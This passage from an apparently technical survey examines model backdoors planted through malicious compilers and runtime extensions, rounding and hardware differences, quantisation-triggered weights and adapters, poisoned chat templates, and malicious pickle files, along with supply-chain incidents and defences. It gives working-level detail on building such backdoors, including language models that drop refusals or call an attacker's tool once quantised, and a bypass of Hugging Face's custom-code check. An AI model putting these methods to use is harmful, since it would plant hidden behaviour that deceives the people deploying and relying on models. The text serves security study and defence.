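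A source audit can help when someone contributes a backend or an optimisation pass to an open project. Automatic tools look for known kinds of programming error, but the insertion code doesn't need to contain any, so a person would have to read it line by line. Clifford and colleagues note that people rarely do this now that compilers are so complex. They advise users of safety-critical models to refuse precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. They also want compiler teams to watch their source closely, even if that means dropping support for some chips.

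A user who still has the original model can also run some live requests through it in eager execution and compare its labels with the compiled model's. Ordinary compilation rarely changes a label, so any disagreement would be worth investigating, although Chen and colleagues show that an unmodified compiler can activate a specially prepared trojan. This check doesn't depend on the style of the trigger, but it detects the trojan only if someone triggers it on a request that the user happens to check. Checking every request would take more time than compiling saves.

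### A malicious extension to the runtime

Runtimes also accept outside code. Programs such as ONNX Runtime let separate packages add operations, rewrite the graph or run parts of a model on particular hardware, partly because chip makers want their processors to be supported. These extensions work directly on the model's data in memory, since copying it would be slow. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, July 2026) describes a malicious extension of this kind. The attacker might publish it as a tool for speeding up models on PyPI, the Python Package Index, from which most Python users install packages. The victim's training script, model and compiler contain no malicious code.

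An extension's access depends on the runtime, and is greatest during training in ONNX Runtime. Each training step computes gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the error, and then an optimiser applies them. ONNX Runtime makes the gradients available between these two stages, so an extension can read and change both gradients and weights. In PyTorch, code gets similar access only through hooks, which are documented points for attaching extra functions. A TensorRT plugin receives only the inputs to its own operation, and only when a finished model runs.

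The main attack makes a model learn a trojan from a single poisoned picture. An accomplice contributes the picture to a public dataset, with the trigger in view and the wrong label. The accomplice also adds a faint noise pattern, c, which the extension can generate from the same secret number. During training, the extension computes a score for every picture x:

score = (x · c) / (c · c)

The dot means multiplying each pixel value by the matching pattern value and adding up the results. For example, if four grey pixels have the value 0.5 and the pattern is (1, −1, 1, −1), adding the pattern at a strength of 0.05 gives 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.45. The score is then (0.55 − 0.45 + 0.55 − 0.45) / 4 = 0.05, compared with 0 without the pattern. In a full-size picture, thousands of values contribute, so the score still detects the pattern if routine processing changes some of them.

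When the extension finds the marked picture, it subtracts the noise so that the model learns the visible trigger instead. It then adds the picture to the next 200 batches of training data and multiplies the gradient by five, which gives the picture about 1,000 times its usual influence. A larger multiplier might produce gradients that look abnormal.

Rahaman and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with two known triggers: a white square (BadNet) and a slight warping of the whole picture (WaNet). The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over three runs, after training with one poisoned picture.

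| Dataset | BadNet alone | BadNet with extension | WaNet alone | WaNet with extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

The researchers claim over 97% on all three datasets in their introduction, but their measurements support that only for CIFAR-10. In their explanation, they count one picture as 0.02% of the training data, which a factor of 1,000 raises to 20%. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so one picture is 0.002% and the effective share would be closer to 2%, unless they count only the pictures in one class.

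The attack ran first in a Python script and then as part of ONNX Runtime, with almost the same success rates. This match shows that the attack works inside a real runtime. It isn't a second, independent measurement, because both versions started from the same partly trained model and used the same data and random seed.

Two filters for training data found 72% to 100% of the attack's poisoned pictures when these made up at least 2.5% of the data, but missed the picture when there was only one. Five malware scanners raised no alarm about the extension. Rahaman and colleagues explain that no public rules cover this kind of trojan, so the result reflects a gap in the rules rather than the scanners' ability to detect what they were designed for. A monitor that used timing and summaries of each layer's activity did no better than guessing.

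The finished model has the same number of operations and the same file size as a clean one, because the trojan is in the weights. Removing the extension after training therefore does not remove the trojan, and the owner would have to retrain the model with a clean runtime. To remove ImpNet's trojan, the owner only has to recompile the original model with a clean compiler.

The extension can also leak a company's training settings, such as the learning rate, which can take weeks of computing to find. In tests with five language models, it hid 14 bits of settings in the weights, spreading each bit over 1,024 of them. The accomplice recovered every bit in all 57 runs. Another version trains the model to answer certain ordinary-looking questions with code words, so the accomplice can get the settings with nine queries to a public interface. This version adds one to three training passes at the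 end, which a developer who watches training time might notice.

Both of these attacks need an outside accomplice, but Rahaman and colleagues also describe others that don't, including sabotaging training and altering a finished model's scores as it runs.

For defence, they recommend checking where packages come from and disabling unused extension interfaces. Neither measure limits what an approved extension does after it loads, so they also suggest a trusted layer that would restrict each extension to the data it needs, record its changes to the graph, and rerun a sample of steps on a separate system. Measuring energy use and data traffic might also help. They have not built any of this and expect difficulties, because legitimate extensions perform many of the same operations as malicious ones and there is no standard form to compare an optimised graph with.

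Rerunning steps looks promising against the single-picture attack, since the extension has to alter about 200 batches. If a developer reran one training step in 100, chosen at random, the chance of checking at least one altered step would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The developer would need a record of each batch from before the extension changed it, and the rerun would have to differ from the original step by more than normal rounding. An inserted picture with a gradient five times its normal size would probably cause a large enough difference.

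### How attackers have reached machine-learning packages

All of these attacks depend on getting altered software onto someone's machine, and attackers have done that to machine-learning developers several times. One case, in December 2022, involved Triton, the part of PyTorch's model compiler that generates code for graphics processors. PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) got Triton from a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the standard installer gave PyPI priority.

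According to PyTorch (2022), people who installed the nightly build on Linux with that installer between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. It took the place of Triton, a compiler component that PyTorch did not load by default. If a program loaded Triton, the package sent the attacker login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The stable releases were unaffected.

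Clifford and colleagues cite this incident to show that a malicious backend is a realistic threat. The incident is better evidence for the risk of installing a compiler as machine code, because the attacker didn't need to get a contribution past PyTorch's reviewers.

Rahaman and colleagues cite LiteLLM, a package that lets programs call more than 100 language models through one interface. They date its compromise to 2024, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates it to 24 March 2026. An attacker uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. These versions searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. The project's public source code was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the malicious code, as with Thompson's login program. The package had over 95 million downloads a month, according to the Mozilla.ai blog post *Hardening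 Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

A second attack, in October, used LiteLLM's official release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced it to a key that the company accidentally published in May and failed to revoke. On 10 October the attacker used this key to steal an access token from the owner of the GitHub account that stores LiteLLM's code. The attacker used that token to steal two engineers' tokens, redirect the release system to a malicious repository, start a release with one stolen identity and approve it with another. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rules that week, though the owner's token would have let the attacker change them anyway.

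LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version on 21 October, so checking the signature would not have protected users. The version was on PyPI for less than two hours. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models they gave access to.

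LiteLLM does not compile models or handle their weights, so neither attack is a direct precedent for ImpNet or (A)iSpy. But Microsoft found that the October malware ran every time Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Many training scripts are written in Python, as is the TVM function that Clifford and colleagues altered. An attacker with this much access could have tampered with a compiler or a training run on the same machine, though there is no public evidence that anyone tried.

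### Has a model compiler done this outside a laboratory?

No public report documents a model compiler or runtime extension inserting a trojan into a model outside a laboratory. Childress and colleagues count two Protect AI scanner entries as confirmed cases, but neither entry identifies a compromised compiler.

The package attacks suggest one reason no cases are known. Stolen credentials are useful within hours, while a trojan in a model is useful only if the attacker can later present the trigger to a model that makes a valuable decision. Most criminals have little reason to wait, though a government or a patient fraudster might. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. Malware that steals credentials has to read private files and contact an outside server, and defenders can watch for both. A trojan like ImpNet does neither, and it leaves the model's answers unchanged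 until someone supplies the trigger.

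## Trojans that honest compilers, chips and quantisation switch on

ImpNet and (A)iSpy depend on a malicious tool, but an attacker who supplies the model doesn't need one. The supplier of the road-sign classifier can choose its weights so that the model passes every test in eager execution but contains a working trojan once the city compiles it, even with an unaltered compiler. Moving the model to another graphics card or quantising it can have the same effect. Each of these steps slightly changes the numbers inside the model, and the attacker has chosen the weights so that this change determines the model's answer.

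### Rounding and the order of arithmetic

A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits. Around 100 million, the numbers that a computer can store in this format are 8 apart, so it rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the steps:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Compilers change the order of arithmetic when they merge operations or split long sums between processor cores. In a split sum, each core adds up its share before the program combines the partial sums. The rounding may differ from that of a single core adding the numbers from first to last.

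Different chips also give different results for the same calculation. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) filled a 100-by-100 grid with the value 0.01 and had two Nvidia graphics cards add up the squares of the cells. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. Neither card is faulty. The software picks a different multiplication routine to suit each card, and the two routines group the numbers differently when adding them.

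### DcL-BD, a trojan that appears after compilation

Chen and colleagues designed an attack called DcL-BD, short for deep learning compiler backdoor. The attacker publishes a model and expects the victim to test it, compile it with a known compiler and deploy it. The trigger is a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in the top left corner of the picture. The attacker wants this behaviour:

| Picture | Original model | Compiled model |
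|---|---|---|
| Without the patch | Correct label | Correct label |
| With the patch | Correct label | Attacker's label |

The attacker starts by splitting the network at its first activation function, the step that turns negative numbers into zero. The small part before this point gives almost the same numbers in both versions. But if a number falls just above zero in one version and not in the other, the activation function outputs a positive number in the first and zero in the second.

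Next, the attacker adjusts the pixels of the patch until the first part responds to it more strongly than to any ordinary training picture. The strength of this response distinguishes pictures with the patch from pictures without it, but does not yet distinguish the compiled model from the original.

The guard bias is a constant that the model subtracts just before the activation function. To choose it, the attacker runs pictures with and without the patch through the first part of the model, both before and after compilation, and looks for a value that only the compiled model exceeds, and only when the patch is present. The attacker first looks for a value that works for 95% of the pictures and, if there is none, lowers that threshold five percentage points at a time.

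Suppose that, for a picture with the patch, the original model computes 5.0000000 at some point and the compiled model computes 5.0000005. No 32-bit floating-point number lies between these two values. A guard bias then subtracts 5, so the original model passes on 0 and the compiled model passes on about 0.0000005. An ordinary picture might give 3.2 in both models. Subtracting 5 leaves −1.8, and because negative values are replaced with 0, both models pass on 0.

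Later layers can multiply a signal of half a millionth into a much larger one, but a signal of zero stays zero. Three layers that each multiplied the signal by 200 would raise it to about 4, which could easily change the winning label. In a real network, this multiplication is spread across many weights.

To find those weights, the attacker fine-tunes the second part of the network on all four combinations in the table, with the correct label for three and the attacker's label for the fourth. Compiled programs usually lack the functions needed for training, so the attacker takes the first part's outputs from the compiled model and feeds them into an uncompiled copy of the second part.

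When Chen and colleagues left out either the trigger optimisation or the guard bias, about 66% of pictures with the patch received the attacker's label both before and after compilation. This made the attack a conventional trojan, which tests on the original model could catch.

They tested the full attack on six image classifiers with three main compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), each on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. The abstract reports a 100% attack success rate after compilation, but the detailed results show exactly 100% in 20 of the 36 combinations and rates as low as 96.64% in the others. Before compilation, the patch produced the attacker's label about as often as random guessing would. On ordinary pictures, the compiled and uncompiled versions of each model agreed at least 99.91% of the time. Accuracy was 0.3 to 3 percentage points lower than in a clean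 model.

Chen and colleagues ran four trojan detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) on the prepared models before compilation, when the patch has no effect, so the detectors had little to find. The models' scores were close to those of clean ones. STRIP works by altering inputs and measuring how the outputs change, so a tester could also run it on a compiled model. The paper reports no such test, so these results don't show whether the detectors would miss the trojan after compilation.

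A Trojan prepared for one compiler sometimes also worked with others, especially on ordinary processors. The attacker can prevent this by treating the other compilers' results as "uncompiled" when choosing the guard bias. In one small model prepared this way, the attack succeeded 99.79% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics card and about 10.8% of the time, the level of chance, in the five other settings. Testing the model after compiling it with TVM would have revealed nothing wrong. The attack also reached 100% success on one model with two further compilers, and 99% on text classifiers whose trigger was a harmless-looking sentence or code comment.

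In all the image experiments, the researchers added the patch digitally. The first filters of an image classifier each cover a very small area, so their outputs inside the patch depend only on the patch. This probably explains why one threshold works for so many pictures. It also suggests that a printed sticker would fail, as with ImpNet's image trigger.

### "Natural triggers" in popular models

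Chen and colleagues also looked for this effect in models that nobody had tampered with. They compiled 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face with PyTorch's compiler and searched for pictures that a model would label differently once compiled. They altered ordinary photographs until a model's two highest scores almost tied. If the original and compiled models then chose different labels, the researchers replaced the least important pixels with random values, as long as the two models still disagreed on at least 80% of the resulting pictures. They call the remaining pixels a natural trigger, and they found such triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

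These triggers are large. In one example, the researchers could randomise 25,373 pixels. If that model takes 224-by-224-pixel images, a common size, the other 24,800 or so pixels, about half the image, had to keep their computed values.

This is weak evidence of a practical attack. Someone who can rewrite half of a picture can use an ordinary adversarial example, which fools the model whether or not it has been compiled. The attack also only switches the model's output between two labels that were already almost tied. The researchers filled the rest of each picture with random values, so the results don't show that the same pixels would change the label of a normal photograph.

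Every classifier has inputs on which two labels tie, and rounding decides some of those ties. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on clean data and still found 88 to 126 such triggers per 1,000 inputs, as expected if near-ties are normal in classifiers. These triggers are not trojans because nobody put them into the models.

### The Universal Optimization Backdoor in language models

In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models with an attack they call the Universal Optimization Backdoor. It works only when the prompt contains a trigger word and the software runs the model in an optimised way. The attacker controls only the weights.

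The attack uses the gated layers that most language models contain. In these layers, one set of numbers (the gate) controls how much of another set passes through. A function called SiLU first leaves large positive gate values nearly unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. For example, it turns 3 into 2.86 and −3 into −0.14. If a gate value is positive in optimised execution but negative in eager execution, the two versions of the model behave very differently from that layer on.

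To find a usable difference, the attacker runs the model in both modes on 300 prompts that end with the word "TRIGGER" and records the gate's inputs in a layer near the end of the model. They then select the 200 rows of gate weights whose results differ most between the modes.

To amplify the difference, the attacker computes a direction

v = S⁻¹(μₒ − μₑ)

where μₒ and μₑ are the average recorded numbers in optimised and eager execution, and S measures how much the numbers vary within each mode. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives more weight to differences that are small but consistent. The attacker overwrites all 200 rows with this direction, at five times the strength of an original row. In the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, this changes 2.44% of the gate's weights. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the later layers on the same four combinations as in DcL-BD.

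Wang and colleagues tested seven models with 1 to 8 billion weights on four tasks: judging film reviews, deciding whether a medical treatment is safe, deciding whether a robot should carry out an action, and choosing between two software tools. They used three kinds of optimisation. Inductor is PyTorch's compiler, CUDA Graphs records a sequence of graphics-card operations and replays it, and INT8 stores weights as 8-bit whole numbers. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer to a prompt with the trigger word, averaged over all models and tasks.

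| Optimisation | Eager execution | Optimised execution |
|---|---|---|
| Inductor | 10.9% | 85.1% |
| CUDA Graphs | 41.0% | 61.7% |
| INT8 | 3.6% | 95.4% |

The attack works best with INT8, which changes the numbers most. With CUDA Graphs it is barely selective, because the trigger word alone produces the attacker's answer in 41% of cases. CUDA Graphs replays recorded operations, which doesn't by itself change any arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to other choices the software makes. The 61.7% figure is slightly high, since the paper's 28 individual results average 59.8%.

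They then moved the models prepared for Inductor, without further changes, to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The success rate fell to an average of 55.3% and was at least 50% in 17 of the 28 cases.

These figures need some caution because every task has only two possible answers, and the researchers compared the model's scores for those two answers instead of letting it write freely. In 8 of the 28 cases, the unmodified model already gave the "attack" answer to at least 79% of prompts with the trigger word. The original Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, approved the medical treatment in every prompt with the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary medical prompts was 1%, while many fine-tuned models scored exactly 100%. Such extreme scores suggest that nearly all the test questions in a task had the same correct answer, and that a model could score 100% by always giving it.

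Each result also comes from a single run on 80 test prompts, so a rate of 85% has a chance error of about four percentage points. The contrast between eager and optimised execution is better evidence than the success rate alone, and it is large for Inductor and INT8. Ordinary fine-tuning without the gate edit produced a much smaller contrast. On the medical and film-review tasks with Inductor, it reached 57.4% success and kept the correct answer in eager execution 59.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% and 89.5% for the full attack.

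The evidence for bypassing safety training is weaker. Wang and colleagues print one example, a request for hacking advice, in which the model's output opens with a sentence of refusal under eager execution and with agreement under optimised execution. But both outputs then offer a strategy.

### A photograph that changes label with the graphics card

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* describes backdoors that depend on which graphics card runs the model. A company might check a model on cheap cards during development and run it on faster ones in production. The attacker chooses a photograph in advance and makes the model mislabel it only on the production card, so engineers who investigate the error on their development machines cannot reproduce it.

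Möller and colleagues first train the model until the two highest scores for the chosen photograph almost tie, while penalising any other change to the weights. Then they generate 256 variants of the model. Half reorder the model's internal values, which changes the order of the additions but would make no difference in exact arithmetic. The others have five flipped bits in the weights. If no variant gives different labels on the two cards, they repeat both steps, up to six times. On one type of model, creating the tie alone gave a 56% success rate, and adding both kinds of variant raised this to 96%.

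They tested three image classifiers on five Nvidia setups: an H100, an A100, an A100 divided into virtual parts, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For each pair of setups, they made 100 attempts with different photographs. Average success was between 94% and 100% for every model and card, with one exception. The whole and divided A100 gave bit-for-bit identical results on ResNet, so the attack had no difference to exploit. On another model, the two gave different results despite using the same chip. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

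The attack can also single out one card from all the others, with success rates of 64% to 99%. But it affects only photographs the attacker chose beforehand. It worked more than half the time with up to four photographs in the same model and was ineffective with five.

The attacker also has to submit almost exactly the same file. The attack survived noise of up to about 1,000 times the gap between neighbouring storable numbers. For a pixel brightness between 0.5 and 1, that is about 0.00006, compared with 0.0039 for one level of ordinary 8-bit colour. A second photograph of the same stop sign would differ by far more, so this attack, too, suits uploaded files better than a road camera.

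### Fine-tuning, noise and precision as defences

All three attacks rely on tiny numerical differences, so a defender might try to break them by introducing a disturbance. The table shows the attacks' success rates after such defences. For the hardware attack, the rates count only attempts that had worked before the defence.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | Noise in the input | Different precision |
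|---|---|---|---|---|
| DcL-BD, three models | 100% | 4.8% to 24.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Universal Optimization Backdoor, Inductor | 85.0% | 0.6% | 47.1% | 77.1% |
| Universal Optimization Backdoor, INT8 | 95.5% | 23.9% | 72.2% | 95.5% |
| Hardware-triggered | 100% | 0% to 6.0% after one step | Little effect up to 1,000 steps | 10% to 25% |

Fine-tuning on clean data was the most effective defence in every case. With Inductor, it reduced the Universal Optimization Backdoor's success rate to at most 2% on each of the seven models. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues credit this result to three defences together, but only fine-tuning achieved it. Fine-tuning did much worse with INT8, leaving success rates of up to 49.7%.

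Chen and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, the smallest of their DcL-BD models still gave the attacker's label for 24.43% of patched inputs. A clean version of this model gives that label 9.95% of the time by chance, so the patch still had an effect. The hardware attack was much more fragile. One training step on 256 pictures removed at least 94% of the working cases, because the attack needs a photograph on which the model's scores for different labels are tied, and it is very hard to preserve that tie when the weights change.

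Higher precision reduces rounding, so eager and optimised execution gave nearly the same answers with the Universal Optimization Backdoor, but in most cases both unexpectedly gave the attacker's answer. With Inductor, the share of triggered prompts answered correctly in eager execution fell from 89.1% to 23.0%. A tester who knew the trigger word could therefore raise the precision to expose the trojan before deployment. Raising the precision without testing for the trojan would leave the model about as dangerous as before.

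Fine-tuning requires clean data, computing time and another round of tests. It can also activate a trojan. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack in which a model looks harmless until the buyer fine-tunes it.

### Trojans that wait for quantisation

Quantisation changes a model much more than reordering does, so an attacker doesn't need to amplify the difference as much. Quantisation attacks are also older. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) used rounding to make image classifiers mislabel chosen inputs after quantisation, according to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026). The first attacks trained the normal and quantised behaviour at the same time, which was unstable. Later work on image classifiers split the process into two stages, and *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended that approach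 to language models.

Simple quantisation methods split the weights into blocks. They divide each weight by the largest absolute value in its block and round the result to the nearest entry on a fixed list. Suppose the list runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and the largest weight in a block is 0.8. A weight of 0.29 becomes 0.29 / 0.8 = 0.3625, which rounds to 0.25. When the model runs, it uses 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 instead of 0.29.

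Any weight between 0.1 and 0.3 in this block also ends up as 0.2. The attacker can therefore change the original weight within that range without affecting the quantised model, as long as the block's largest weight stays the same.

The attacker first fine-tunes the model to misbehave in both its original and its quantised form, then calculates the range in which each weight can change without altering the quantised model. Finally, the attacker trains the original model to behave well again and, after each training step, moves any weight that has left its range back to the edge. The original model becomes harmless, while the quantised model is guaranteed to be exactly the malicious one produced by the first fine-tuning. To cover several quantisation methods at once, the attacker keeps each weight within the range that all the methods share.

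In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues attacked StarCoder-3b, a model that writes code. Before the attack, 70.5% of its test completions had no detected security flaw. After the attack, the figure was 82.6% for the full-precision model, so a buyer comparing security scores at full precision would have preferred the attacker's model to the original. When the attacked model was quantised to 8 bits, the figure fell to 2.8%.

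This attack needs no trigger in the prompt, because the quantised model misbehaves on ordinary requests. It is therefore easy to carry out, but also easier to notice if somebody tests the quantised model.

The method above doesn't work on the more complex formats that many people use at home. GGUF, the file format of the popular programs llama.cpp and Ollama, includes a family of methods called k-quants. These try different scales for each small group of weights and keep the one with the smallest overall error. Changing one weight can therefore affect how the others round, so an attacker can't calculate exact safe ranges.

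Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, solved this with approximate ranges. They let each weight move only from its current value towards its quantised value, which usually leaves the rounding unchanged, and they froze the weights that most influence the scales. Enough of the malicious model survives even if some weights round differently afterwards.

The table shows their results for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B when they prepared it for one k-quant format at a time. The ranges cover five formats from 2 to 6 bits.

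| Behaviour | Original model | Prepared model, full precision | Prepared model, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected flaws | 71.5% | 99.7% to 100% | 13.5% to 20.0% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% to 1.7% | 21.7% to 29.3% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% to 0.7% | 48.5% to 86.9% |

A single model prepared for nine formats at once also worked with all of them, although less evenly. For example, the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's ranged from 23.9% to 85.9%. In a separate test, Egashira and colleagues prepared Qwen2.5-3B so that attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded 8.0% of the time at full precision and 93.7% after 4-bit quantisation.

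Volunteers often convert popular models to quantised GGUF files and upload them for others to use. A volunteer who uses genuine software and follows the normal procedure could unknowingly distribute a malicious model under their own good name.

Egashira and colleagues found that adding random noise to the weights before quantisation can undo the attack, presumably because it pushes many weights out of their ranges. The right amount of noise depends on the model. A level of 0.001 restored the security of Qwen2.5-3B's code without much harm, but it reduced the quality of Llama 3.1 8B, for which 0.0001 was enough. The researchers found these levels by trial, and a user who doesn't know what the attack does would have no security score to guide the choice.

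### Quantisation attacks in 2026

Two papers from 2026 extend these attacks. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* keeps the two steps, adding a behaviour and then removing it at full precision, but changes the training objective for both. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* applies the attack to machine translation in a military setting. In tests, the prepared models never confused friend and foe at 16-bit precision, but after quantisation they swapped the two in up to 85.02% of cases.

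*AGENTQ* (2026) targets agents, which are language models that can use software tools. In one test, a user asks for the return on a $1,000 investment. At 16-bit precision, the agent calls the correct calculator. With 4-bit weights, it calls the calculator and then a second tool that stands in for the attacker's collection point. This happened in all ten runs, but the researchers had switched off random variation in the model's answers, so the runs are little more than one result repeated.

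In earlier attacks, the attacker had to supply the entire model, so a buyer could avoid them by downloading the model from its original developer. That safeguard fails against the attack Li and colleagues published in November. Their attacker leaves the original model untouched and supplies only an adapter, a small file of additional weights that specialises a model for one task.

A tester examines W + A, where W is the trusted model's weights and A is the adapter's contribution. After quantisation, the user runs Q(W) + A, where Q(W) is W after rounding. The attacker trains A to respond to the rounding error, Q(W) − W, which anyone can compute because the trusted model is public. Training on several quantisation methods at once makes the adapter work with settings the attacker has never seen.

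The researchers built three such adapters. One filters dangerous content but, after quantisation, lets through requests about a forbidden subject such as controlled drugs. Another labels negative financial news as neutral, and the third selects the wrong software function. Each gives wrong outputs only on one subject or kind of request, and its output is always in the correct format, so it should not trigger an error in the program that receives it.

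Researchers are also developing defences. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* treats the malicious change as a direction in the weights that a defender can subtract. *ReQOR* (2026) compares the internal values of the full-precision and quantised models on harmless requests and repairs the differences that quantisation introduced. The defender doesn't need to know whether the model contains a trojan or what it would do. An attacker who knew about the repair might try to keep the malicious difference from showing up on harmless requests. The adapters of Li and colleagues already do this to some extent by behaving normally outside their target subject.

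### Testing the version that will run

Testing the original model reveals little about any of these trojans, so a buyer needs to test the version that will run. For the road-sign classifier, that means testing the compiled model with the same compiler version and settings, precision and type of graphics card as in production. The batch size (how many pictures the model processes at once) should match too, because Möller and colleagues found that changing it disabled some of their attacks and left others intact. If the city later changes any of these, it needs to repeat the tests. It should also deploy the compiled file it tested, because compiling again on another machine may lead the compiler to choose different routines.

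Li and colleagues propose a paired audit for adapters. The tester asks the same questions before and after quantisation, compares both sets of answers with the correct ones, and looks for groups of questions in which quantisation has added more errors than the user can accept. Checking each group separately is important because an adapter that fails only on drug-related requests could still score well overall.

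Testing the quantised model is more likely to expose a trojan if it doesn't also need a trigger in the input. The quantised Llama model of Egashira and colleagues needed no such trigger, and in the 6-bit format it wrote code without detected security flaws only 19% of the time. If a tester checked ten independent pieces of its code, the chance that all ten would pass is 0.19¹⁰, less than one in ten million. The tester would have to check for security flaws, not just whether the code runs.

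DcL-BD is much harder to find this way. Its compiled models agreed with the originals on at least 99.91% of ordinary pictures, so a comparison on 1,000 photographs would typically show no more than one changed label. Compiling a clean model occasionally changed a label too. Running a trojan detector on the deployed version could still find the trojan, because the trigger has an effect there. The city could also fine-tune the model on its own photographs before compiling it, then test the compiled result. Fine-tuning would weaken a DcL-BD trojan even if the city did not know the trigger.

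## Ordinary malware carried inside model files

Testing the deployed version shows the city how its classifier labels photographs, but a model file can also carry malware that attacks the computer. Such malware might steal passwords or give an outsider control of the machine while the model's answers stay completely normal. (Security companies often call the second kind a "remote access trojan", though it has nothing to do with a model's predictions.)

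Malware in a model file and a trojan learned in the weights need different defences. If the city runs a classifier with a learned trojan on an isolated computer, the classifier will still misread stop signs that carry the sticker. Isolation would make password-stealing malware almost harmless, because it would find no passwords and could not send any data out. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a trojan in the weights, but it comes too late to stop a program that runs as soon as someone opens the file.

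### Code that runs when someone loads a model

Many models still use pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out. *MALICE IN CHAINS*, a HiddenLayer presentation by Janus, Bonner and Wickens, reports that the interpreter has about 70 instructions, four of which make it possible to run code. Together, these four can import and call any function available to Python, so a file can start a program while Python is rebuilding the weights.

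Harmless models use these instructions too, because PyTorch calls a function to rebuild each block of weights. In an example from Janus and colleagues, the scanner Fickling warned about several ordinary calls as well as the malicious one, though it worded the warning about the malicious call more strongly. Scanners therefore leave many files undecided. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 recent and popular repositories on Hugging Face and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Hugging Face's own scan had labelled 8,859 files, 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A user who refused everything marked "caution" would lose about a third of these files. A "safe" label isn't a guarantee, since researchers built two malicious models for *PickleBall* (2025) that got past two leading scanners.

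Restricting what loading can do is safer. PyTorch has a weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, and PickleBall enforces a loading policy. Other formats have similar problems. Keras files can contain small functions that run as layers of the model, and TensorFlow's SavedModel format includes operations that read and write files, so a malicious graph could copy a secret file into the model's output.

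A repository can also contain Python files next to the weights, with a configuration file that names the code for building the model. Loading such a model runs a stranger's code, so Hugging Face's libraries won't load it unless the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code.

In 2026 the security company Zafran found several ways around this safeguard in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*). If the user hadn't named a custom component, the loader turned the missing name into "None.py" and ran any file with that name, which the check did not flag. An attacker could also change the configuration file in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the loading. Another variant skipped the check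 when the user loaded a local copy.

Hugging Face fixed these flaws on 1 May by moving the check to the step that loads the code, which confirms that they were real. Zafran also warned that an attacker who controlled a popular repository could compromise some users by briefly changing its configuration, but only Zafran's own tests support this, and the company has a commercial interest in such warnings. Zafran reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models.

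### Hidden instructions in chat templates

A language model reads a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. Before each reply, a short program called a chat template builds this sequence and marks who wrote each part. The template comes with the model, and it can contain conditions. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to each template, with this effect:

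| User's latest message | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Contains the trigger phrase | Hidden instruction + normal prompt |
| Doesn't contain it | Normal prompt |

This attack is a trojan with a trigger, but it leaves the weights unchanged and runs no conventional malware on the computer. The researchers tested it on 18 models and four runtimes. With the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Other hidden instructions made the models include a web address of the attacker's choice more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change.

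Many runtimes execute templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that prevents them from starting other programs. A sandbox doesn't stop this attack, because the malicious template only adds text to the prompt, as templates normally do. Filters that examine the user's message don't help either, since the malicious text isn't in it. One defence reduced the attack's success rate on one model from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task. The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that the attack bypassed every defence in two tests with AI agents.

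A buyer can find the added lines by comparing the template with the one the model's developer published. The comparison would also flag harmless changes, because many organisations edit templates to add their own instructions. But a large site could probably review templates centrally. In April 2026, the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

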